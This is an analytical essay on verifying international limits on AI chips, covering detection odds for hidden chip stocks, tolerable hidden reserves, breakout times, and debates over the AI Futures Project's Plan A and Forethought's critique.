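Inspections find little unless other methods narrow the search. If inspectors made their 30 visits a year at random among 2,000 large data centres and similar sites, they would have a 1.5 per cent chance a year of visiting the one that held hidden chips. If satellite images and a tip reduced the list to 20 sites, they could visit them all. But even with a good tip, a party might hesitate to demand a visit, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention always have.

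### How the yearly odds add up

Several weak detection methods can together make a fairly strong one. If insiders have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a project in a given year, intelligence services 10 per cent and audits 5 per cent, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 23 per cent.

Likewise, if each year carries an independent chance d of discovery, the chance of staying hidden for n years is (1 − d)^n. The table gives this chance for two values of d. Its last row also has an average chance of discovery of 20 per cent in the first year, but assumes that half of all projects are easy to find and half are well hidden.

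| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 77% | 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 35% for half of projects, 5% for the other half | 89% | 80% | 57% | 44% | 31% |

Inspectors are likely to catch a violator only if the project takes a long time. If the yearly chance of discovery were 40 per cent, a project that needed only two to eight months, because the violator had stored chips and a powered site ready, would have a 71 to 92 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed.

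Storing chips for years gives inspectors more time to find them, but the chance of discovery in any given year is probably lower than during installation and training. Suppose a reserve has a 5 per cent yearly chance of discovery during five years in storage, and a 40 per cent yearly chance during the eight months of installation and training. It would then have a 55 per cent chance of staying secret throughout.

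These calculations assume that each method's chance of success in each year is independent of the others, which overstates the odds of discovery. If few people know a project's purpose, there are fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer people for foreign spies to recruit and fewer for inspectors to interview. One government may control the witnesses, the sales records and access to the site. Challenge inspections usually follow a tip, so they add little when the other methods have failed.

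The odds of discovery in different years are also linked, because the projects that survive the first few years are mostly the well-hidden ones. In the last row of the table, 87 per cent of the projects still secret after five years belong to the well-hidden half, so the chance of finding one in the sixth year has fallen from 20 per cent to 9 per cent. Five years without a discovery should make inspectors more confident that no hidden project exists, but if one does, they are less likely to find it.

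Discovery can become more likely over time because staff retire, quarrel with their superiors or change their minds, and because a later intelligence report may clarify earlier ones. Nobody knows how far this offsets the advantage of the well-hidden projects.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project tried to quantify all this as part of its *AI 2040* scenario. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement called Plan A, which takes full effect in early 2030. Both countries move their chips into licensed data centres that the other can audit. The analysis assumes that China cheats as competently as it can. It combines a model of how many chips a state could divert with a model of how fast AI would advance on those chips.

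Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the estimate that 98.5 per cent of chips could be tracked. Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project has published several other figures for the chips that would escape, and readers have confused them. The next table converts these figures using the scenario's world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The conversions are approximate because the stock would be larger by the time the agreement began.

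| What the figure describes | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips left over if 98.5% are tracked | 1.5% | 3 million |
| What China could divert if it began a year before the deal (80% interval) | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
| The median of that estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| What China has in the storyline about a covert project | 0.25% | 500,000 |

The central estimate is that a well-run diversion could obtain 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers it later. The figure of 500,000 applies to one scenario. The 98.5 per cent estimate leaves slightly more chips untracked than the upper end of the interval for diversion, so it is best read as a cautious lower limit on what inspectors could find.

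The project's interval is a share of the whole world's computing power, but Astral Codex Ten treats it as a share of China's when it says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in audited sites. If China held a tenth of the world's stock, as it roughly does now, 1.4 per cent of the world total would be 14 per cent of China's chips. The interval also covers only what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might strongly suspect a violation well before they had such evidence.

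Researchers at MIRI made a similar guess about their own draft agreement, expecting between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents to escape monitoring. That is between 0.05 and 2.5 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, a wider range than the AI Futures Project's but centred on similar values. They expect the number to fall as chips wear out, though they know of no good estimate of how long that takes.

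To win, a covert project would have to stay secret and advance fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent in the storyline with 500,000 H100-equivalents, and concludes that the attempt would not be worth making. In a reply to a critic, one author gave about a 10 per cent chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The same author thought it about 50 per cent likely that the agreement would have collapsed or badly weakened by then.

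The result holds even if inspectors are not very good. With a 15 per cent yearly chance of discovery, a project would have a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden from 2030 to 2040. If it also had a 50 per cent chance of finishing in that time, its overall chance of success would be just under 10 per cent. With the mixture of well-hidden and badly hidden projects in the earlier table, the overall chance would be 15 per cent.

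### Why the covert project is so slow

The estimate depends on the covert project needing ten years or more, which several readers doubted. The agreement in the scenario begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. It also requires companies to publish their research, though not their models' weights. One reader asked why China would need more than a decade to do one more year of work when it could read everyone else's results.

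The authors replied that computing power is the main driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. Before the deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project would have. The project would also struggle to get research help from the best AI systems allowed under the agreement, because their use would be monitored. Plan A also deliberately holds back better algorithms, because they leak to covert projects, and lets AI advance mostly by adding chips, which avoids that problem.

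The outcome then depends on how well governments can slow improvements in algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, the covert project would make up a 200-fold shortage of chips in about three years. If the agreement only halved that pace, so that each sixfold fall took two years, the project would need about six. One critic doubted that regulators could slow research by more than a factor of two, because they would have to argue over hundreds of small, harmless-looking improvements with companies and countries that wanted them approved. The paper's answer is that a duty to publish would itself discourage companies from paying for such research. That seems likely to have some effect, but relying on it for a decade would be risky.

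Another reader worried about a sudden breakthrough. The human brain, by a common estimate, performs about as many operations per second as a single H100, so a covert project with 1.5 million H100s would have ample hardware if it found a design as efficient as the brain. The paper considers this unlikely because sudden advances that need far less computing power than frontier systems use have been rare, and researchers have long tried to imitate the brain without success.

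The authors' confidence about detection also rests partly on reliable lie detectors, which do not exist yet. They say that by 2040 these, along with better ways to audit AI systems, would make both sides very confident that no covert project existed. Inspectors could simply ask senior officials whether they were hiding chips. But the authors put the chance of getting reliable lie detectors in such a scenario at only about two-thirds. Without lie detectors, the authors still think a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered, but they are less sure. They add that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further research could improve the analysis considerably.

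A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog questioned the conclusion that cheating would not be worthwhile. The commenter argued that China might well sign and cheat, since it would gain from slowing America down whether or not its secret project succeeded. That gain is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, because China would get the same slowdown by complying, and discovery of a secret project could end the slowdown.

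The paper's odds suggest that insurance is a better motive for hiding chips. If an agreement has an even chance of failing within ten years, a government might keep a hidden reserve so that it would be ahead when the limits ended. It would not need to win in secret, or even take the chips out of storage, before then.

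## How much hidden stock would make a ceiling worthless

Inspectors are unlikely to find every hidden chip, so negotiators would have to decide how many missed chips are acceptable. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with missiles and nuclear tests. American officials developed a standard based on how much a violation would matter and how soon the other side could respond.

### Catching a violation before it matters

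In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). A militarily significant violation is one that could undermine another party's security. The Reagan administration considered this standard too lax because the Soviet Union might also break rules in ways that did no military harm. The administration introduced the term "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might call for a political response.

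The 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles, for example, hardly affected the military balance, but American officials still saw them as a sign of bad faith.

The two standards were similar in practice, especially when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, testified in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would notice a militarily meaningful force. Nitze defined effective verification as monitoring that reveals cheating early enough to act before the cheater gains a strategic advantage (cited in Carnegie Endowment, 2020).

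By Nitze's definition, verification of a chip agreement could still be effective if inspectors missed a few dozen chips, but not if they missed a reserve large enough for a government to finish a dangerous training run, or gain a decisive lead, before other governments could stop it.

Sceptics of arms control also ask whether other parties could undo the damage from cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* says the worst kind of treaty is hard to verify and leaves its other members little ability to deny a violator the benefits of cheating. A trained AI model is a benefit that is hard to deny, because copies of it would survive the seizure of the chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that monitoring provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after the violator has trained and copied the model.

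### Three inspections or seven

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in a 1985 book on verification that total certainty is impossible. Governments therefore have to decide how much cheating would be significant, and they argue about this both internally and with each other. The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban are an example.

The United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Inspectors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismometers, so they would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. Both governments also knew that inspections were opportunities for spying.

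Suppose seismometers recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose at random which to visit. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 4 per cent chance of including it and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 37 per cent with three inspections and 68 per cent with seven. Seven inspections would therefore be far better than three against a long series of tests, but neither number would offer much protection against a single test. The right number of inspections depended on how many secret tests would change the military balance, which seismologists could not determine.

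Opponents of a ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but whether it was practical depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. The two governments never agreed on a number of inspections, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required them.

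Daley expects a similar argument over limits on AI training. Some objections would expose real weaknesses, and others would be attempts to kill the agreement by demanding more certainty than any inspectors could provide.

### The most chips a safety ceiling can tolerate

If a ceiling is meant to prevent a dangerous training run, the breakout formula gives the largest hidden stock it can tolerate:

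H = F / (s × u × W)

H is the smallest number of hidden chips, in H100-equivalents, that could finish the training run within W, the time a hidden cluster can train before other governments find it and stop it. F is again the target compute, and s (peak speed) and u (utilisation) keep their earlier values.

With W at 180 days, H is about 18,400 for a run of 10^26 FLOP and 184,000 for 10^27. The table gives other combinations.

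| Training time before the cluster is stopped | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| 90 days | 370 | 3,700 | 37,000 | 370,000 |
| 180 days | 180 | 1,800 | 18,400 | 184,000 |
| 365 days | 90 | 900 | 9,100 | 91,000 |

Reasonable assumptions could lead to very different values of H. A sceptic of an agreement who believed that 10^25 FLOP was dangerous and that discovery would take a year could tolerate only 900 hidden chips. A supporter who thought the danger began at 10^27 FLOP and expected to stop a cluster within 90 days could tolerate 370,000, about 400 times as many.

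W has to include the time it takes to respond to a violation as well as the time it takes to discover it. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, a paper by the Deep Cuts commission of American, Russian and German experts, describes responding to violations as probably the weakest part of verification. If governments needed 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors would have only 120 of the 180 days to find the cluster.

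Assembly gives inspectors extra time because they can discover a cluster while the violator is still building it. If other governments could find and stop a cluster 300 days after construction began, and assembly took 120 days, W would be 180 days. If the violator had installed its chips before the agreement started, the cluster could train for all 300 days, and H for a run of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 11,000.

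The tolerable stock for a 10^26 FLOP run is 18,400 chips, which a state could probably hide from satellites at a single site. For 10^27 FLOP, it is well above the 100,000 chips at which a single site becomes difficult to hide, although a state could divide the chips among several sites. An agreement aimed at the larger run could therefore rely partly on searching for big data centres, while one aimed at the smaller run would depend mostly on counting chips and on informants.

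The count would have to be more accurate in countries with more computing power. A hidden stock of 18,400 would have been 0.13 per cent of the computing power in the United States at the end of 2025 and 0.9 per cent of that in China.

### How certain discovery has to be

The formula treats W as a fixed deadline, but nobody could guarantee stopping a hidden cluster by day 180. If outsiders had a 40 per cent chance of finding it in any given year, they would have only a 22 per cent chance of finding it within 180 days. They would need about 16 months for an even chance and four and a half years for a 90 per cent chance.

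The hidden stock that governments can tolerate therefore depends on how much risk they will accept. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would be about 6,700 chips if they were satisfied with a 50 per cent chance of discovery and about 2,000 if they wanted a 90 per cent chance. These figures assume that governments could stop the cluster as soon as they found it.

The figure of 2,000 may be too strict, because few developers would attempt a run lasting more than four years. If the longest run worth attempting took 740 days, as Rahman assumed for a strict agreement, the tolerable stock would be about 4,500. However, a violator might accept a slow run if it had no other way to get the model.

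Governments may also not need a high chance of discovering a violation before training ends. A state that would suffer heavily if caught might be deterred by even a 22 per cent chance of discovery. Congressional Research Service analysts note that concealment has other drawbacks, since a violator has to build or alter facilities and may have less confidence in weapons it has kept hidden. But deterrence works poorly if the gain is large enough, and a state that expected a permanent lead from one successful training run might accept a higher chance of being caught.

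### Better algorithms shrink the tolerable stock

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous model to a third, they also cut H to a third. The tolerable stock would fall from 18,400 to 6,100 for the smaller run and from 184,000 to 61,000 for the larger one. To keep tolerating the original number of chips, other governments would have to stop a cluster within 60 days instead of 180.

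Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement in algorithms each year. At that rate, the tolerable hidden stock for today's 10^26 FLOP run would fall below a single chip after nine years. The trend may well slow before then, since one H100 has too little memory to train a large model in the usual way. Even so, making a safety ceiling last a decade would require slowing research on algorithms as well as limiting chips, because inspectors could not count chips carefully enough to keep up with a tolerable stock that shrinks by two-thirds every year.

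### Keeping two rivals in balance

If a ceiling is meant to keep two rivals in balance, the importance of a hidden stock depends on its size relative to the number of chips the other side may lawfully use. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, set a similar ceiling of 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads for each country. The Moscow Times (2010) argued that hundreds of extra warheads would give a cheater no strategic advantage, because the other country could still retaliate after an attack. With both countries at the limit, 310 hidden warheads would have given the cheater 20 per cent more than its rival. Under a limit of 100, the same 310 would have given it about four times as many.

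AI may not offer this kind of protection. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on mutual vulnerability, but that the leader in a race that might produce a lasting AI monopoly has less reason to accept limits. A country with the second-best AI might have no way to retaliate, in which case a hidden advantage of 20 per cent could matter much more in chips than in warheads.

The effect of extra chips on research speed is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 post about open questions in its scenario, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the rapid, AI-driven phase of AI progress six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for small differences, research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.78, because 10^0.78 is about six. A party that secretly added 10 per cent to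 its computing power would then advance 7.7 per cent faster and gain a lead of about nine months over ten years.

The next table applies this to three ceilings on each party's chips. It shows the number of hidden chips, how long those chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP on their own, and how much they would speed up research if the cheater could use them alongside its lawful chips. The largest ceiling is about equal to the AI 2027 *Compute Forecast*'s estimate of the world's chip stock in 2025.

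| Hidden share of the ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10 million | Gain in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 chips, 9 years | 10,000 chips, 331 days | 100,000 chips, 33 days | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5,000 chips, 1.8 years | 50,000 chips, 66 days | 500,000 chips, 7 days | 3.9% |
| 10% | 10,000 chips, 331 days | 100,000 chips, 33 days | 1 million chips, 3 days | 7.7% |

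A party concerned only with balance might tolerate a hidden share of 5 per cent under any of these ceilings, because the gain in speed is the same. A party trying to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP could accept that share under the lowest ceiling, but it would be too large under the other two. With W at 180 days, the tolerable hidden stock is 18,400 chips, which is 18 per cent of the lowest ceiling, 1.8 per cent of the middle one and 0.18 per cent of the highest.

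Applying the strictest percentage everywhere would not solve the problem. Under a ceiling of 100,000 chips, a limit of 0.18 per cent would require inspectors to account for all but about 180, even though those 180 chips would need 50 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. An agreement would need two limits on hidden stock, an absolute number for safety and a percentage for balance, and hidden stock would have to stay within the stricter one.

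The percentage also depends on what the declared chips are allowed to do. If an agreement reserved nine-tenths of them for running existing models, only a tenth would be available for research. A hidden stock equal to 5 per cent of the ceiling would then increase the cheater's research computing power by half and speed up its research by about 37 per cent.

A covert project could even overtake lawful research if the agreement slowed the lawful work enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with a tenth of the lawful researchers' computing power would advance at about a sixth of the speed those researchers could reach without restrictions. If the agreement slowed the lawful researchers by more than about a factor of six, the covert project would be faster. A strict agreement can therefore tolerate a smaller hidden share than a loose one.

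This also explains why the AI Futures Project can accept such a large hidden stock in its scenario. In the project's central estimate, China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. With W at 180 days, that many chips would be safe under the formula only if the dangerous run required more than about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. The plan relies instead on lawful AI staying far ahead of a covert project with less than 1 per cent of the world's chips.

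### The case against a low ceiling

The AI Futures Project's scenario restrains algorithms and lets the stock of chips grow. One reader proposed the opposite on LessWrong. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many of their existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. They would also disperse the engineers who know how to build more. The reader expected that if the agreement collapsed, rebuilding the supply chain and training a leading model would take 10 to 20 years.

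In reply, the AI Futures Project warned that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage in a world full of chips, but might gain a lot in a world that had dismantled them. By 2040, such a project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030. Its 100,000 chips would then match one to ten million chips running the 2030 algorithms, and nobody else would have a large cluster.

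This objection is strongest if most hidden chips were missing from the opening declarations, because destroying declared chips would not reduce their number. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the declarations miss 1 per cent, or 200,000. If the parties then destroyed all but one million of their declared chips, the hidden stock would go from about 1 per cent of the size of the declared stock to 20 per cent. If they kept only 100,000, there would be twice as many hidden chips as declared ones.

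Lawful AI could also protect the rest of the world against a covert system, for example by finding weaknesses in computer networks before an attacker did. Governments that had given up most of their chips would have less of this protection. If the agreement then broke down, a party with a hidden reserve could start training at once, while its rivals might need a decade or more to rebuild their factories.

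A low ceiling might also make cheating more tempting. Baker points out that weak verification gives states a reason to break an agreement before others do. A government that suspected its rival of hiding 100,000 chips would have more to fear under a low ceiling than under a high one, and might hide some of its own as a precaution.

### The case for a low ceiling

The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain thought covert projects would be less dangerous in that world, partly because a secretly developed AI would have fewer machines to exploit. In the high-ceiling scenario, such an AI could help its owner seize a few per cent of the world's huge clusters and connect them to an economy already full of robots and drones. Three per cent of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents would be six million, or 60 times a covert reserve of 100,000. In a world with one million lawful chips,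 three per cent would be only 30,000. There, the owner would have to build most of its chips, robots and weapons from scratch, and other governments would probably notice.

The reader also put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70 per cent. Governments that had destroyed their own factories would probably be willing to bomb such a project, and potential cheaters would know this. The estimate is one person's guess, but large orders of networking equipment, or a group of AI researchers with no visible employer, would look more suspicious in a world that had closed its AI industry.

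Hidden chips would also wear out, after about five years of use by the reader's estimate, and a world without advanced factories would have no replacements. Similarly, in the 1980s, before the first START treaty, the United States worried that the Soviet Union might have hidden mobile missiles. By 2010 American officials were less worried, partly because any such missiles would have been ageing and probably lacked proper maintenance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

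A low ceiling would also make the collapse of an agreement less dangerous. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised the AI Futures Project's plan because it would pile up "dry tinder", meaning chips that governments could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the rules failed. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this criticism and says limiting chips instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. Another commenter on the scenario thought heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if researchers were free to improve algorithms.

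### Where the two sides differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the two aims of a ceiling. If a single run of 10^26 FLOP would be catastrophic, a high ceiling offers no protection against a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the main question is which ceiling would make the reserve easier to find. If the aim is to stop one country from dominating the others, the reserve becomes more valuable as the other countries' stocks shrink.

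The two sides also make different assumptions about what a covert AI would need. A state that wanted to build a robot army would need factories, which would be easier to spot in a world with little advanced industry. But 100,000 chips could run thousands of copies of a trained model, which might be enough for cyberattacks or further AI research without any visible construction. The argument that a poorer world gives a covert project less to exploit is therefore much stronger for a robot army than for cyberattacks or AI research.

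Another open question is how quickly a covert project could improve its algorithms by itself. Under a high ceiling, the project could copy published research that lawful companies had tested on enormous clusters. A low ceiling would leave less of this research to copy, and the project would have to make discoveries with its own chips. If most progress depends on large experiments, a low ceiling would slow the project considerably. But if researchers can make most discoveries on small clusters, the project could keep advancing after others had stopped. The AI Futures Project lists this question as a subject for further research.

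The claim that a low ceiling makes cheating easier to notice is only partly convincing. Closing AI data centres would leave fewer innocent sites to cause false alarms. But most data centres mainly do other work, and the reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain expected little effect outside the AI industry. Many ordinary data centres would therefore remain to confuse the search, along with empty AI data centres that a covert project could use.

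The commenters also disagreed about motives. The reader who favoured dismantling the supply chain thought that neither the United States nor China would want a covert project, because governments willing to accept such a plan would be afraid of AI. Another commenter replied that each country would still gain an advantage from building a slightly more powerful AI than the agreement allowed, and that if both thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. This reply is persuasive if the danger rises gradually as AI improves, but much weaker if governments believe that the next improvement could destroy them too.

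Negotiators could avoid choosing between a high and a low ceiling at the start by lowering it in stages as the count improved and old hidden chips wore out. By 2010, for example, after 15 years of counting and monitoring Russian missiles, American inspectors knew far more about Russia's stockpile than in the late 1980s. But algorithms would also improve while the ceiling was being lowered. If they improved threefold each year, the number of hidden chips a safety ceiling could tolerate would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, probably much faster than inspectors could reduce the number they had missed.

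## Openly seizing declared chips, and the time left to respond

Even a perfect count of a government's chips would not stop it from openly misusing them. It could expel the monitors and use its declared chips, already installed and powered, for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones.

One contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan argues in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) that the collapse of a deal is a bigger and more underrated risk than covert projects. Arms control agreements do collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, but the last one expired in 2026 after a three-year suspension over Ukraine.

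### Breakout without assembly

Declared chips need almost no assembly, so their breakout time is little more than the training time. One million lawful H100-equivalents in a single cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. A hidden reserve of 10,000 chips in storage would need 451 days to do the same, including 120 for assembly. Under a generous ceiling, declared chips, which inspectors watch every day, can therefore allow a much faster breakout than a hidden reserve.

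The ceiling on declared chips would have to be about 9,100 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, or 91,000 for 10^27, to give the one-year breakout time that negotiators wanted for Iran. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The formula overstates how quickly a very large stock of chips could complete a training run, because a country's chips are spread over many data centres and the steps of a run have to happen in sequence. A run of 100,000 one-second steps would take 28 hours on any number of chips. But some single sites are already large enough for a quick breakout. Colossus 2, for example, had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026.

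A government could also pool its companies' chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At 35 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, still 800 times the smaller target. A new project on that scale would have to find the electricity, which working data centres already have.

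### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in July 2026 that an agreement could make a later race more dangerous than it would have been without one. Its *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses the AI Futures Project's plan. Under that plan, as Forethought reads it, computing power would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

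The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Forethought assumes that ten times as many chips would make this process about five times as fast, so a hundred times as many would make it 25 times as fast and 10,000 times as many about 600 times as fast. The next table shows how long an explosion would take in later years if it would have taken one year in 2030. It also shows the results if ten times as many chips made the process six times as fast, which is the AI Futures Project's central estimate, and the results for the ends of that estimate's 80 per cent interval.

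| Speed-up from ten times the chips | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times (Forethought) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 figures extend the relationship across a factor of 10,000, and experiments that have to run in sequence would probably slow the process well before that point. The 2033 figures require less extrapolation, and even in the slowest case, other governments would have only a month to respond.

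Algorithms would accumulate too, because governments would ban the use of dangerous new methods but not their publication. A government that left the agreement could then adopt them all at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt a breakout, and each might start early for fear that another would.

Forethought does not think this always counts against a deal. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. The argument is strongest if the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the extra chips could then create a new danger.

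Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Kokotajlo, 2026) that if a deal broke down, the parties might race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as they had before it. His plan therefore includes a way to destroy the chips built after the deal and return both sides to roughly their old positions.

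### Placing chips within a rival's reach

Under what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American sites. Placing the sites in a third country is meant to let China destroy them without bombing American soil or killing anyone.

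The messages would have to be frequent. If each one allowed a chip to run for a week, a government could use its chips for up to a week after the messages stopped. About 470,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. If the messages were daily, finishing the run before the chips stopped would take 3.3 million. But shorter intervals would also make it easier for a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel to shut down lawful AI services in hospitals and businesses.

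The lock also has to keep working while the chips are held by a government that wants to remove it. Scher and colleagues say their coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant controls for chips. Forethought warns that a violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism before openly breaking the deal, and could fly in troops to defend its data centres abroad. It suggests banning each country's forces from the area around that country's own sites.

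If Europe caught up and became a third power, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe by itself, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

Host countries might also refuse. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada were chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the economic benefits were large enough.

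If the scheme worked, it would undo the growth in chips since the deal, which answers Forethought's main objection, but it would not produce a long breakout time. Forethought notes that each country would keep a stock equal to its pre-deal chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach. One per cent of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, once installed, would perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days.

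### Whether anyone would press the switch

Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would destroy its rival's chips if the rival broke the agreement. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks first expects retaliation. Here, the country enforcing the agreement has to attack first. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China could avoid that loss by leaving the American sites alone and joining the race.

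China would also come out of the exchange weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario's 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 per cent. China has 8 per cent of the chips in cold storage and the United States has 80 per cent. Mutual destruction would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. The United States might also have copied its new model's weights to safety before the attack.

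To enforce the limits, the other side would have to destroy the violator's chip factories, and the robots able to build more, as well as its data centres. Otherwise the violator could soon replace what it had lost. By the 2030s of the scenario, these factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. A government would destroy them only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was worse, and its successors might not agree.

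As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but would turn a false alarm into a catastrophe. If each side's system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 18 per cent. Nobody knows whether engineers could make the real chance much lower, because they could not test the system against an actual breakdown.

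In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic pointed out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that a dangerous AI project had begun. This objection is weaker when a government seizes chips openly, because expelling the monitors is a clear signal. It is much stronger if a government secretly starts the forbidden work at its declared sites and plans to defend them when caught. Its rival would then have to decide how to respond based on ambiguous evidence, with perhaps a few days before the work was finished. Each government would also know that the other might strike or start its own run first for the same reason.

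The critic also objected that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn while in use, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. A government could also use the switch for unrelated reasons, for instance if its economy depended less on AI than its rival's. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none, and invited proposals for better procedures.

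The design would let any one of two to five powers start a worldwide shortage of computing power, but the one that did so would suffer too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum whom Mowshowitz also quotes, considers this better than a switch that lets its owners disable other people's chips and keep their own. The harm to whoever starts the shortage discourages abuse, but it also discourages enforcement.

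### Fewer chips, or chips that are harder to combine

The most direct way to lengthen an open breakout is to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using current AI models. They accept that this could make breakout time too short, and rely on strong verification and the will to enforce it. A seized site with 100,000 chips would need eight hours to finish a run forbidden by the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

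Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. It admits that bigger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in numbers nobody can interpret, and that new algorithms are likely to leak to covert projects. Its main argument for starting this way is that governments could easily add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. That is true of chips, but governments also could not take back an algorithm, just as they could not undo what Iran had learned about centrifuges.

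Governments could instead disperse the chips. Suppose a party's million H100-equivalents were in 100 data centres of 10,000 each. One site alone would need 331 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, but the sites could train a model together. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites wastes a third of the computation, the 100 sites would waste about 60 per cent of it and finish in eight days instead of three, plus the time needed to get them working together. Dispersal would also make monitoring more expensive and give an attacker 100 targets instead of one.

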